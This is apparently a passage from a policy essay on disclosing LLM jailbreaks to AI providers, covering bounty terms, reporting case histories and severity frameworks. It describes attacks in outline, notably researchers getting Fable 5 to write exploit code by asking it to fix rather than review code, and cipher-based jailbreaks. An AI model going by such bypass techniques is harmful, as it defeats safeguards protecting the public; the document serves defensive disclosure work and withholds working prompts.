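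A report leads to a patch in time only if it reaches staff who can act on it, they decide to act, and their change stops the attack before publication. If these chances are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, then

*f* = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The numbers are invented, but the breakdown is useful because authors can do more about some obstacles than others. For example, they can try a second address when nobody answers at the first, but they can't improve a company's filter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise the companies severely, yet they think a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it. If they are right, *f* is low mainly when reports get lost or companies choose not to act.

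### Where a researcher can send a report

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading providers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies' main programmes pay a bounty but require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret. The table combines these findings with Anthropic's own terms from March and May.

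| Provider | Route | Who can use it, and for what | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme | Accepted applicants, for jailbreaks that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | NDA covering prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic | Bounty programme | Accepted applicants, for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | NDA covering even resolved jailbreaks |
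| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak programme, opened in mid-2026 | Anyone, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No NDA; researchers coordinate the timing of publication with Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Email address for model problems | Anyone, for any jailbreak | No NDA, but unclear terms on publication |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | Users, about a particular answer | None described |
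| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Safety email address | Anyone, for problems with a model | None described |
| Meta | None found for jailbreaks | | |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak and gives participants free access to a model with the same filters as the public one. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Anthropic grades each report against an internal rubric and alone decides whether the harmful information is substantial enough for a reward. OpenAI also grades reports against a rubric that researchers can't see, and it has the same consent requirement.

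A researcher who signs such an agreement needs permission to publish, which a duty to give notice does not require. That may suit someone who wants the money and has no paper to write, but it is a bad deal for academics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it legally unclear whether participants may also report the jailbreak to other companies. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when the company may not pay.

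An NDA prevents a participant from publishing an attack before the company can respond, but silence is harder to justify once the company has resolved the attack. A "resolved" jailbreak may still work, as Kuszmar says his did. That is a reason to withhold the prompt, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't say that the jailbreak existed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that someone who stays outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that helps with weapons. However, in its general bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic asks people who find jailbreaks to email a dedicated inbox with enough detail to reproduce them, although it excludes jailbreaks from rewards.

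It is less clear that reporting a jailbreak there is safe for the researcher. Anthropic promises safe harbour to researchers who follow its policy in good faith, and an acknowledgement within three business days, but these promises may not cover jailbreaks, which are outside the programme. Anthropic also presumes good faith only when the sole purpose of the testing is to find vulnerabilities and report them to the company, and a study meant for a conference hardly fits that description. Reports must also be "unconditional", and a message that names a publication date might not qualify.

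Anthropic's policy says that the company fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it also asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until they have written confirmation. Read literally, the second term would let the company block a paper by never replying. A researcher who has signed nothing could reasonably treat it as a request and publish after a fair wait, though possibly without safe harbour.

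The other companies offer less. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback button, they could label an answer as unsafe but got no acknowledgement and had no way to follow up. Google warns on its legal form that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither the button nor the form lets a researcher explain the method behind an answer, which an engineer would need to know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that testing for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage rules, and that safe harbour may not apply where a company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme.

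### Barton-Cooper's reports from September 2025

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, found a universal jailbreak in September 2025 and confirmed within days that it worked on three of four leading models. That month he began reporting it to every affected company he could find a way to reach, through both official channels and personal contacts. The contacts mattered because official channels often did not lead to the right team. Most researchers don't know anybody on those teams.

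In October he wrote to SpaceXAI's safety address. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that a model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

He later tested 23 models from seven providers, sending each 179 harmful requests. Three newer Anthropic models gave no fully harmful answers, while an older one had given them every time. With no successes in 179 requests, the jailbreak's average success rate could still be as high as 1.7 per cent, but even that would be a very large improvement. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also resisted, apart from one answer that was probably a scoring error. Google's newer models generally did better than its older ones, though none was immune.

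The most surprising change was in SpaceXAI's models. Grok 4 had been among the easiest to jailbreak in autumn 2025, but in the later tests it gave fully harmful answers to only 20 of the 179 requests. A newer model, Grok 4.5, gave one harmful answer, which was incomplete. Barton-Cooper thinks SpaceXAI may have acted on his report, although nobody has confirmed this. A company that sends only an automated reply may still fix the problem, so authors can't take the lack of a personal reply as proof that nobody read their message.

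He says that some developers have fixed the weakness, while others have kept releasing models without addressing it. When he published his results in 2026, he left out the prompt. He reasoned that the techniques it combined were already public, so a general description would add little danger, but the reusable prompt could do serious harm. The results for each model could help defenders and show the public that the problem persists. He had already sent the prompt to the affected companies he could reach, and he offered to share it with the others and with government AI safety institutes.

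Barton-Cooper was unsure how much detail he could safely publish, and he thinks an independent researcher should not have to decide that alone. His decision was reasonable. After many months of reports, waiting longer would probably have achieved little at the companies that had not acted, but the prompt still worked on some models.

### Rivasseau's reports in April and May 2026

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, a September 2026 paper by Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University, gives a more exact record. Rivasseau sent a report to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May. That day, Rivasseau also reported the problem to OpenAI through a web form and twice to Google through the tool inside Gemini.

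OpenAI's support staff replied within days. Rivasseau sent them a full transcript and an explanation, and they said they had passed the findings to the responsible teams. Google did not reply. Rivasseau got no meaningful answer from Anthropic's safety address, and then wrote to researchers whose email addresses appeared on the company's papers. One of them answered, received a detailed report and promised to circulate it.

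By 7 May at the latest, Anthropic's general bounty policy named a separate address for jailbreaks. Rivasseau, who had used the address that Anthropic gave for model safety reports in 2024, found no other way to report one. Nobody knows whether a message to the newer address would have fared better, but even a careful researcher missed it. Sometimes a company may seem not to care about a report because the report went to a neglected inbox.

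Authors therefore have reason to use more than one route. If two routes each have an independent 50 per cent chance of reaching the right staff, using both raises the chance to 75 per cent. In the example above, one more email would raise *f* from 0.21 to about 0.32.

Two changes followed. On 5 June, Rivasseau noticed that the Google model gave shorter answers with less harmful detail. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which enforced the restriction Rivasseau had recommended. The paper appeared in September without the code, which Rivasseau does not plan to release until it is useless to attackers.

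### Why later resistance proves little

Notice may not have caused these changes. Companies improve their safeguards for many reasons, and a new filter may block an attack that nobody has reported. Their own testers may have found the same weakness, or another researcher may have reported it first. In Barton-Cooper's case, somebody else independently published a similar jailbreak, so the companies could have learned about the weakness from that. Rivasseau acknowledges that there was already a trend towards the restriction Anthropic adopted.

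Timing is weak evidence too. Google's model changed within 16 days of the reports of 20 May, which may have been a response, but Google also updates its models for other reasons, and some of those updates will happen to follow a report. Anthropic released Fable 5 20 days after receiving the second report. It had probably settled much of the model's design by the time that report arrived, so the April report is a more plausible influence.

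A little arithmetic shows how much depends on what would have happened otherwise. Let *v* be the chance that a model resists the attack some months after a report, and *u* the chance that it would have resisted by then without one. If a report never makes a model weaker, the share of later resistance that the report brought about is

(*v* − *u*) / *v*.

If *v* is 0.8 and *u* is 0.6, the report accounts for only a quarter of the cases in which the model later resists. If *v* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.1, it accounts for 80 per cent of them, even though fewer models resist overall.

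*u* is probably high when a researcher compares an old model with its successor, because providers usually improve safeguards between generations. This weakens the evidence from Anthropic's newer models. *u* is probably lower when the same model changes after release, so the improvement in Grok 4 is somewhat better evidence. However, SpaceXAI may have added a general filter for unrelated reasons.

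Nor does an attack that still works prove that the company ignored the report, because its fix may have failed.

Transluce already holds back some examples to check whether a fix works, and researchers could use the same method to help find out what caused the fix. Suppose a researcher sends a provider ten prompts and keeps ten similar ones. If only the reported prompts stop working, the report almost certainly led to the fix, though the fix is narrow. If all twenty stop working, the provider may have used the report to build a broad defence, or it may have improved its safeguards for another reason. The researcher should then hand over the remaining prompts, since they are more useful to the provider than to the experiment.

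Asking the provider is a simpler method. In 2024, OpenAI acted on a report from Carlini and his colleagues before they published, which is better evidence that notice works than either of these histories.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest recent case of a report leading to a fix involved a government order. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

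The US government learned of the Amazon report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (2026) reports that officials feared adversaries could use jailbroken models to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not tell in real time which users were foreign nationals. The government's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison, who ran a script to see when access would end, lost access at 9.59 p.m.

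Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic says less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Moussouris, who also dismissed the danger, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic, which Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her.

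Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. This can be called a jailbreak because the researchers got help that the safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic accepts this but calls the jailbreak minor. It had deliberately set the filter to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the technique got past the filter only for requests within that margin.

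On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about severity. If anyone could get the same help from other models, blocking it in Fable 5 would not have protected many people. But Anthropic ran the comparisons with other models itself, and the government has not published its reasoning. Willison reports that Axios attributed some of the conflict to personality clashes. If that is right, the suspension is a poor guide to how dangerous the jailbreak was.

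Anthropic quickly trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the filter handles variations. The report almost certainly prompted the fix, because Anthropic says it built the filter to stop the behaviour the report described. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

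This case shows what a company can do when its newest product is offline. An academic who emails a safety address puts the company under much less pressure, so 18 days is closer to the fastest response authors can hope for than to a typical one. The fix, a new filter, also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic then opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without an NDA. Researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they may send the same jailbreak to other affected providers. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock.

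Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the programme but note how much it differs from Anthropic's closed one for biological threats. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since help with a biological weapon is at least as dangerous as help with a cyberattack. If they are right, *f* depends partly on how much the last incident embarrassed the provider. The programme is also narrow. The authors in the invented case could use it only if their jailbreak worked on Fable 5 and produced help with cyberattacks.

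### The providers' reasons for caution

Google doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because it thinks they take long-term work to fix. Google is right about the general problem. Anthropic also thinks a model probably can't be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects people to keep finding them.

But a provider can block a particular attack without solving the general problem, as Anthropic did in June. There is also evidence that sustained work helps. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe tests, run by one of them, that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. All four companies faced the same scientific difficulty, so the difference is probably partly due to how much each had invested in safeguards. Google's argument is a good reason not to promise a complete fix within 90 days, but a poor one for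 giving researchers no way to describe an attack.

Providers also have good reason to worry about early release. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores the same four factors as the Frontier Model Forum's framework. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publication can therefore make a jailbreak more severe even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic may also raise the rating when no fix is likely soon, for example because the attack exploits a basic ability of the model. Publishing the prompts for such an attack would expose the public for a long time.

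The same scale could discourage confidential reports, because a company that ranks its work by severity might put them below public ones and take longer to fix the problems they describe. Including a publication date in the report reduces this problem, because staff then know when the attack will become easier to find.

Another difficulty is that the company grades reports about its own products. Under the draft, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what other available tools provide gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. By that standard, the report that led to Fable 5 being taken offline would probably be rated merely informational. That may be the correct result, but the company that benefits from it also wrote the draft and ran the comparisons. Even Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, finds that companies listen but dispute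 how severe the findings are and decide for themselves when to fix them.

Some companies may stay silent for fear of liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks, because injured people could later use the records to show negligence. This is plausible, but silence from an overworked safety team would look much the same from outside. The legal risk also gives researchers a reason to write to a company they expect to do nothing, since a dated report may later help show what the company knew.

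The evidence suggests that *f* varies widely between companies, and between addresses at the same company. In the invented case, suppose the attack still works at all four providers, and *f* is 0.5 at two of them and 0.1 at the other two. If the chances are independent, there is about an 80 per cent chance that notice leads at least one provider to patch the attack before publication, which easily justifies sending four emails. The chance that all four do so is only one in 400. The authors should therefore expect the attack to still work on at least one provider's models after the embargo, and should leave the prompts out of the paper unless they learn otherwise.

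## Telling one provider or all affected providers

Suppose the authors in the invented case had written in March to the provider whose model they used most, and the provider had patched the attack by May. They could truthfully say in the paper that they gave notice and a fix followed. But the attack would still work on the other three services, and readers could see from the paper's results which ones to try.

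A company can deal alone with an attack that works only on its own model. If the attack transfers to other companies' models, publication can harm people through every model it works on, and no provider can patch another's model. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*, part of its guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, describes a similar problem in software. Usually a flaw reaches many products because they share a component, so one company writes the fix and the others install it. Sometimes, though, several companies have each built the same weakness into their own products, and each has to write its own fix. CERT/CC calls this a horizontal supply chain and considers it rare, but it may be common among jailbreaks, since Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked on three of four leading models.

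### What one patch prevents

A fix at one company does not spread to the others by itself. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), published by FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents, gives an example from DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. One DNS program included a protection against a flaw in 1999, and people stressed its importance on public mailing lists. Many other programs still lacked it in 2008, when someone demonstrated a practical attack, so for nine years users' safety depended on which program they relied on. Private reports might not have persuaded the other developers to add the protection either, since they could already have read about it.

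Attackers who use jailbreaks also have more choice than those who exploit software flaws. Breaking into a bank requires a flaw in software that the bank uses, but someone who wants help with a fraud can use any capable model that will give it, and can switch to another when one provider patches the attack.

A rough model shows how much switching matters. Suppose *n* providers each have an equal share of the people who would misuse the attack, and *k* of them patch it. Let *m* be the share of misusers who move to another provider when theirs patches the attack. The share of the harm that the patches prevent is

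(*k* / *n*) × (1 − *m*) when *k* is less than *n*,

and all of it when *k* = *n*, because the misusers have nowhere left to go. With four providers and *m* at 0.8, one patch prevents 5 per cent of the harm, three prevent 15 per cent, and the fourth prevents the remaining 85 per cent. If each provider that receives a report has an independent 50 per cent chance of patching the attack, telling one provider prevents 2.5 per cent of the harm on average, and telling all four prevents 15 per cent. Four emails do six times as much good as one. Most of the harm remains even so, which is another reason to leave the prompts out of the paper.

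In the model, all four services are equally useful to a misuser. If one is far more capable than the others, patching it prevents more misuse than the model predicts. In the Fable 5 dispute, the services were closer to equally useful, if Anthropic is right that other companies' models gave the same help.

Getting the same help from another model does not prove that the jailbreak transferred, because that model might give the same help in reply to a plain request. If it does, it has no safeguard for the jailbreak to get past. Its provider may need to know that the model is too permissive, but patching the jailbreak would not fix that.

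### Fairness between providers and the people they protect

The harm argument depends on numbers that nobody knows, but fairness is also a reason to warn every affected provider. Someone who loses money to a fraud planned with one company's chatbot has the same claim to protection as someone defrauded with the help of another's. If authors warn only the company they know best, they protect some of these people and not others for a reason that has nothing to do with them.

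Telling only one provider also gives it a commercial advantage. Suppose that provider patches its service, and the authors then retest all four services for the final version of the paper. The results will show that the attack fails only on the patched service. A hospital might choose that service without knowing that its provider was warned before the retest.

The company that received the report has little reason to share it with other affected providers. FIRST lists perceived competitive advantage among the reasons companies withhold information from their peers. Longpre and colleagues think the same incentive can leave other systems vulnerable when a researcher reports a flaw to only one developer.

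Fairness alone does not justify notice, because authors could treat all four companies equally by telling none of them. It makes no sense to keep a report from a company that can use it just because another company is hard to reach. But fairness is a reason for authors to try harder to reach the companies where they have no contacts, and to state in the paper which companies they notified and when, so that readers can interpret the results.

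### Relying on one provider to tell the others

Some companies now have a channel for passing reports to each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as one example. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that signed. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks by February 2026.

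A report to one member may therefore reach several. But sharing is voluntary, and an outside researcher has no obvious way to learn whether a company has passed a report on. In February 2026, sharing with companies outside the Forum was still a plan. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to be able to see how much the members use the channel. Authors can ask the first company to warn the others, but they should still write to the others themselves.

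### CERT/CC's note on two jailbreaks

In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a note, VU#667211, on two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services with almost identical wording. One was Inception, which Kuszmar says still worked on Claude long afterwards. Jacob Liddle had reported the other. CERT/CC considered each low in severity by itself, but thought their reach across so many services increased the risk. It listed eight affected services for Inception and seven, not including Meta's, for Liddle's jailbreak.

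The companies did not all get the same warning before CERT/CC published the note on 25 April.

| Company | Date of notice (2025) | Days before publication | Status listed for Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 | Unknown |
| Microsoft, for Copilot | No entry | | No entry |

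Seventeen days is very little time. The Fable 5 suspension lasted about as long, and Anthropic was under far more pressure to act then. CERT/CC gives no reason for the later dates. It may have had trouble finding the right contact, or it may have learned only in April that the attacks worked on Grok, in which case it could not have told X much sooner.

CERT/CC would have had to wait until 28 May to give X 50 days as well. The public, and any business that had built a service on one of the other models, would have gone without the information for another 33 days. That delay may not have been worthwhile for jailbreaks of low severity. For a jailbreak that gave real help with a weapon, the publisher should count the embargo from the last report it sends rather than the first.

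Even an experienced coordinator can leave gaps in its records. CERT/CC lists Copilot among the services affected by both jailbreaks but has no entry for Microsoft, so readers can't tell whether the company received a report.

Readers also can't tell from the note which services had been changed to prevent the jailbreak, or when. CERT/CC writes that various affected companies have provided statements and changed their services. But the note includes a statement only from DeepSeek, and CERT/CC reports that it has received none from the other six companies it lists. Some of them may have answered informally, or the general claim may be a mistake.

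DeepSeek replied on 27 March, three weeks after the report. It called the attack a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protection. It did not deny that the jailbreak worked. The "not affected" status therefore seems to reflect DeepSeek's view of what counts as a vulnerability, and probably does not mean that the attack failed on DeepSeek.

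CERT/CC also publishes the note as a file for software to process, which makes the confusion worse because the format supports only two statuses, "known affected" and "known not affected". Neither fits an attack that worked in March and that nobody has tested since. The file gives a status only for DeepSeek, "known not affected", so a program that read only the statuses would find no affected companies, although the accompanying text names eight affected services. For a jailbreak, a useful entry would give the date and result of the last test on each service.

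CERT/CC published without public confirmation from any named company that the attacks had stopped working. It knew little more about whether they still worked than the authors in the invented case. Its decision was much easier to defend than theirs would be, because seven companies had received a report and the note describes the attacks only in outline.

### Models that the authors have not tested

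Nobody can test an attack on every deployed model. Some services cost too much, some aren't available in the authors' country, and new ones appear while the paper is under review. Authors can still estimate whether an untested model is vulnerable. If they initially think every rate of transfer equally likely, and the attack has worked on *s* of the *t* providers they tested, the chance that it works on the next one is

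(*s* + 1) / (*t* + 2).

In the invented case, the attack worked on all four providers tested, so the chance that it works on a fifth is 5/6, or 83 per cent. If it had worked on three of the four, the chance would be 67 per cent. These figures are probably somewhat high, because researchers tend to write papers about attacks that worked and to choose models they can access. The fifth provider may also have a filter that the others lack. Even so, emailing the fifth provider is worthwhile unless the true chance is very low.

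A report to a provider whose models were not tested should say so and list the models on which the attack worked. The provider can then run the prompts itself without risking an account ban. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* tested only OpenAI's models, and its authors notified only OpenAI. They could have sent the same material to other leading providers in this way. Their evidence that the attack would transfer was weaker, but the material was ready and easy to send.

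Writing to many companies is a burden. CERT/CC once identified more than 23,000 Android apps with similar encryption errors and had to coordinate with thousands of companies. It also quotes Stock, Pellegrino and Rossow, who studied large-scale warnings to owners of vulnerable websites in 2016 and found that the main difficulty was knowing whom to contact. FIRST notes that some finders publish early because they have too many companies to handle, and recommends using a coordinator when several companies are involved.

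Far fewer companies run large general-purpose models, and tools for reaching them are improving. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting system that lets a researcher send one form to several developers, coordinators and databases. If the researcher names a model as affected, the software adds that model's developer to the recipients. They have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

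Somebody other than the authors could also do the testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that two US government bodies do this permanently. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, then test them on models from across the industry. This would identify the affected providers far better than a formula can. It would also give the government early access to working attacks, which some researchers and foreign companies might not trust it with.

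### Leaks and confidentiality agreements

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent chance *ℓ* of leaking the attack during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − (1 − *ℓ*)ⁿ. If *ℓ* is 2 per cent, that chance is about 8 per cent for four recipients and 33 per cent for twenty.

The risk of a leak is a weak reason to leave out a provider when the authors plan to publish the full attack anyway. A leak would bring the harm forward by a few weeks at most, while a provider that received no report will be unprepared on the day of publication. The risk is a stronger reason when the authors plan to withhold the prompts permanently, because a leak would then release something the public would otherwise never get. In that case, the working prompts should go only to companies that can use them to protect people, and other recipients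 can get a description.

Secrecy is hard to keep when a flaw affects many companies, so FIRST suggests another option, in which a finder or company publishes a preliminary notice. The notice gives the names of the affected products, the worst likely consequences and the date when details will follow, but nothing that hints at how the attack works. In 2016 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced fixes for serious flaws five days before releasing them, which gave other companies time to get ready. A preliminary notice about a jailbreak would be less useful to the public, who have no update to install, but it could prompt a provider that nobody had reached to ask for the details.

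Pooling reports in one place is also risky because a store of unpatched attacks is an attractive target. Longpre and colleagues reduce this risk by not storing the reports centrally.

Confidentiality terms are a more serious obstacle, because an agreement with one provider may bar researchers from telling the rest. Researchers can avoid most of this by reporting to every affected provider before signing anything with one of them. If a company won't accept a report without a signature, researchers can send it to the company's public address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want future agreements to include an exception for reports to other affected companies. This seems a minimal demand, since a provider's legitimate interest in keeping an attack on its own model from the public doesn't extend to keeping it from another company whose users face the same danger.

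### Open-weight models and their hosts

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so many companies may run copies of it for their own customers, and these hosts are providers too. The developer cannot change those copies. Each host can add a filter or replace the model, but only on its own service. A report to the developer alone would therefore not reach companies that could act at once.

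CERT/CC describes a similar problem with Android phones, where a fix for one component might have to pass from its developer to Google, then to the phone's manufacturer and the network operator. Each step made it less likely that the fix would reach the user in time. If each of four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, only 41 per cent of users get the fix.

Authors can't find every host, but they can write to the developer, the largest hosting services and the site that distributes the weights. They can also ask the developer to warn other companies it knows are running the model. Transluce's policy allows for notifying hosting platforms. Hugging Face, which distributes many open-weight models, helped develop FLARE-AI and has agreed to work with it.

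Notifying providers can still be useful when private copies of one affected open-weight model will stay vulnerable forever, even though misusers can always turn to those copies. Where that model is weaker than the hosted ones, a patch on the hosted services denies misusers the better help. A person with the skill to retrain a private copy may not need the jailbreak, so publishing it adds most to the danger from people who rely on a host's website. The host can protect the public from those people.

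Released weights strengthen the case for withholding the prompts. Even if every host has been notified, an attacker can try variations of a published attack on a private copy of the model for as long as it takes, without any provider noticing, and then use the best one on a hosted service.

### A test for who counts as affected

Authors often can't know whether the attack works on a provider's model. They should treat the provider as affected if the attack has worked, or probably would work, on one of its deployed models and they have no good evidence that it now fails there.

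One clear success is enough to meet the test. The provider then stays on the list until a thorough retest or a specific explanation from the provider gives the authors reason to remove it. For an untested model, "probably" can mean that the attack worked on at least half of the comparable models they tried and does not depend on a feature that only those models have. If the attack could help someone kill people, a one in ten chance that it works on the untested model should be enough. A provider does not count as affected if its model gives the same help without the jailbreak, or if repeated attempts on its main services have failed.

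In the invented case, all four tested providers count as affected because the attack worked on their models in March and the authors have no later evidence. This is true even though the authors worked mostly with one provider.

Suppose a fifth company runs a general chatbot that the researchers never tested. Given the estimate of 83 per cent, the company counts as affected, and it should get the prompts with a statement that nobody has tested them on its model. If a sixth company has released the weights of a similar model and three hosts offer it to the public, the developer and all three hosts count as affected. A shop that uses one of the four tested services to answer customers' questions does not need its own report, because the provider's patch will normally protect the shop's service too.

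The authors then have nine reports to send instead of four. If that is too many, they can send CERT/CC one report naming all nine companies and ask CERT/CC to confirm that each company has received the report.

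## What a reasonable disclosure process requires

Researchers who plan for disclosure before their first test can avoid most of the trouble that the authors in the invented case face. Lent and colleagues want researchers to treat reducing harm as a design principle from the planning and funding of a project onwards, rather than leave it to an ethics statement at the end. For a jailbreak study, that mainly means keeping good records and allowing time to give the provider notice before publication.

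The order of the steps matters because most depend on earlier results. Researchers record what they tested, judge how serious the attack is and work out which providers it affects. They then notify all those providers on the same day and tell them the publication date. Before that date, they retest the attack and decide what to release. The paper describes everything they did.

### Records of the tests

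Hosted models change without notice, so a record made the same day may be the only evidence of what the researchers tested. It should include the date, the exact model name and version, the channel, the country, the settings, and the complete prompts and answers.

A disclosure needs more than the name of the model, as *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) shows. In August 2024, 495 hackers at the DEF CON security conference looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. OLMo ran with a separate filter called WildGuard. While judging the reports, the organisers found that they had connected the two more loosely than they intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system passed it back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. This made jailbreaks easier, but the hackers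 couldn't see how the two were connected. Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot can't see how its parts are connected either, so they should name the whole product and avoid guessing which part failed.

Researchers should also keep records of the attempts that failed. The software at DEF CON logged every prompt and answer, which prevented participants from showing only the attempts that worked and exaggerating how often they did. A provider also needs the number of attempts to tell whether its patch has reduced the success rate.

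The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the hacker had given one example of a known kind of failure. For a while they paid $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure, but participants submitted so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the first day. The change frustrated one security engineer, but after several talks with the judges he learned to demonstrate broader failures, and he left with $2,350.

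These judges were deciding whether OLMo's documentation needed correcting, which is a stricter test than a safety team should apply. Even a single prompt that gets real help with a weapon is worth reporting immediately. But a report that shows a pattern gives engineers more information, and a busy reviewer is less likely to dismiss it.

### Judging how serious the attack is

Researchers should judge a jailbreak's severity early because it determines how much effort the later steps deserve. A short email is enough for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but a jailbreak that helps people break into hospital computers justifies weeks of following up with companies that don't answer.

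The Frontier Model Forum published the first version of its severity framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains how the framework scores each of the four factors mentioned earlier from 0 to 3.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools provide | The model helps with cyberattacks about as well as one with no safeguards |
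| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model throughout | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

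The scores add up to a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits the effect of the other three. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps someone flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak adds little, however easy it is to use. A jailbreak that scores 0 may still be harmful, and companies should deal with it under their ordinary policies.

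Publication makes an attack easier to find, so authors should score ease of discovery twice, once for the attack as it stands and once for the day after the paper appears. The difference shows how much the paper would add to the danger.

Anthropic's draft scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, came out four months earlier. Mitchell (2026) reported it on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Its four factors have slightly different names, and their scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

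The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if one of the model's answers is dangerous by itself or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another unfixed weakness. Anthropic also separates expertise in attacking computers, which falls under capability gain, from expertise in using language models, which falls under ease of weaponization. A jailbreak that requires great skill with chatbots may still produce work that impresses a professional hacker.

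Severity can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The Forum's baseline changes in the same way, so authors should date their severity judgement and name the tools they compared the model with.

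It is unclear how far the Forum drew on the earlier draft. Tom's Hardware calls the two strikingly similar and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version. Some common origin seems likely, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's partners on its own draft included Google and Microsoft, which are also founding members.

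Neither framework can settle an argument yet. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on its ratings before then. Both frameworks also cover only cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that helps with fraud or a biological weapon has no official score. But the four factors make sense for other subjects, and authors can write a paragraph on each without adding up the numbers.

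Both also leave out how many companies the attack affects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* includes this in a formula for its own bounty programme:

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*R* + 0.30*F*).

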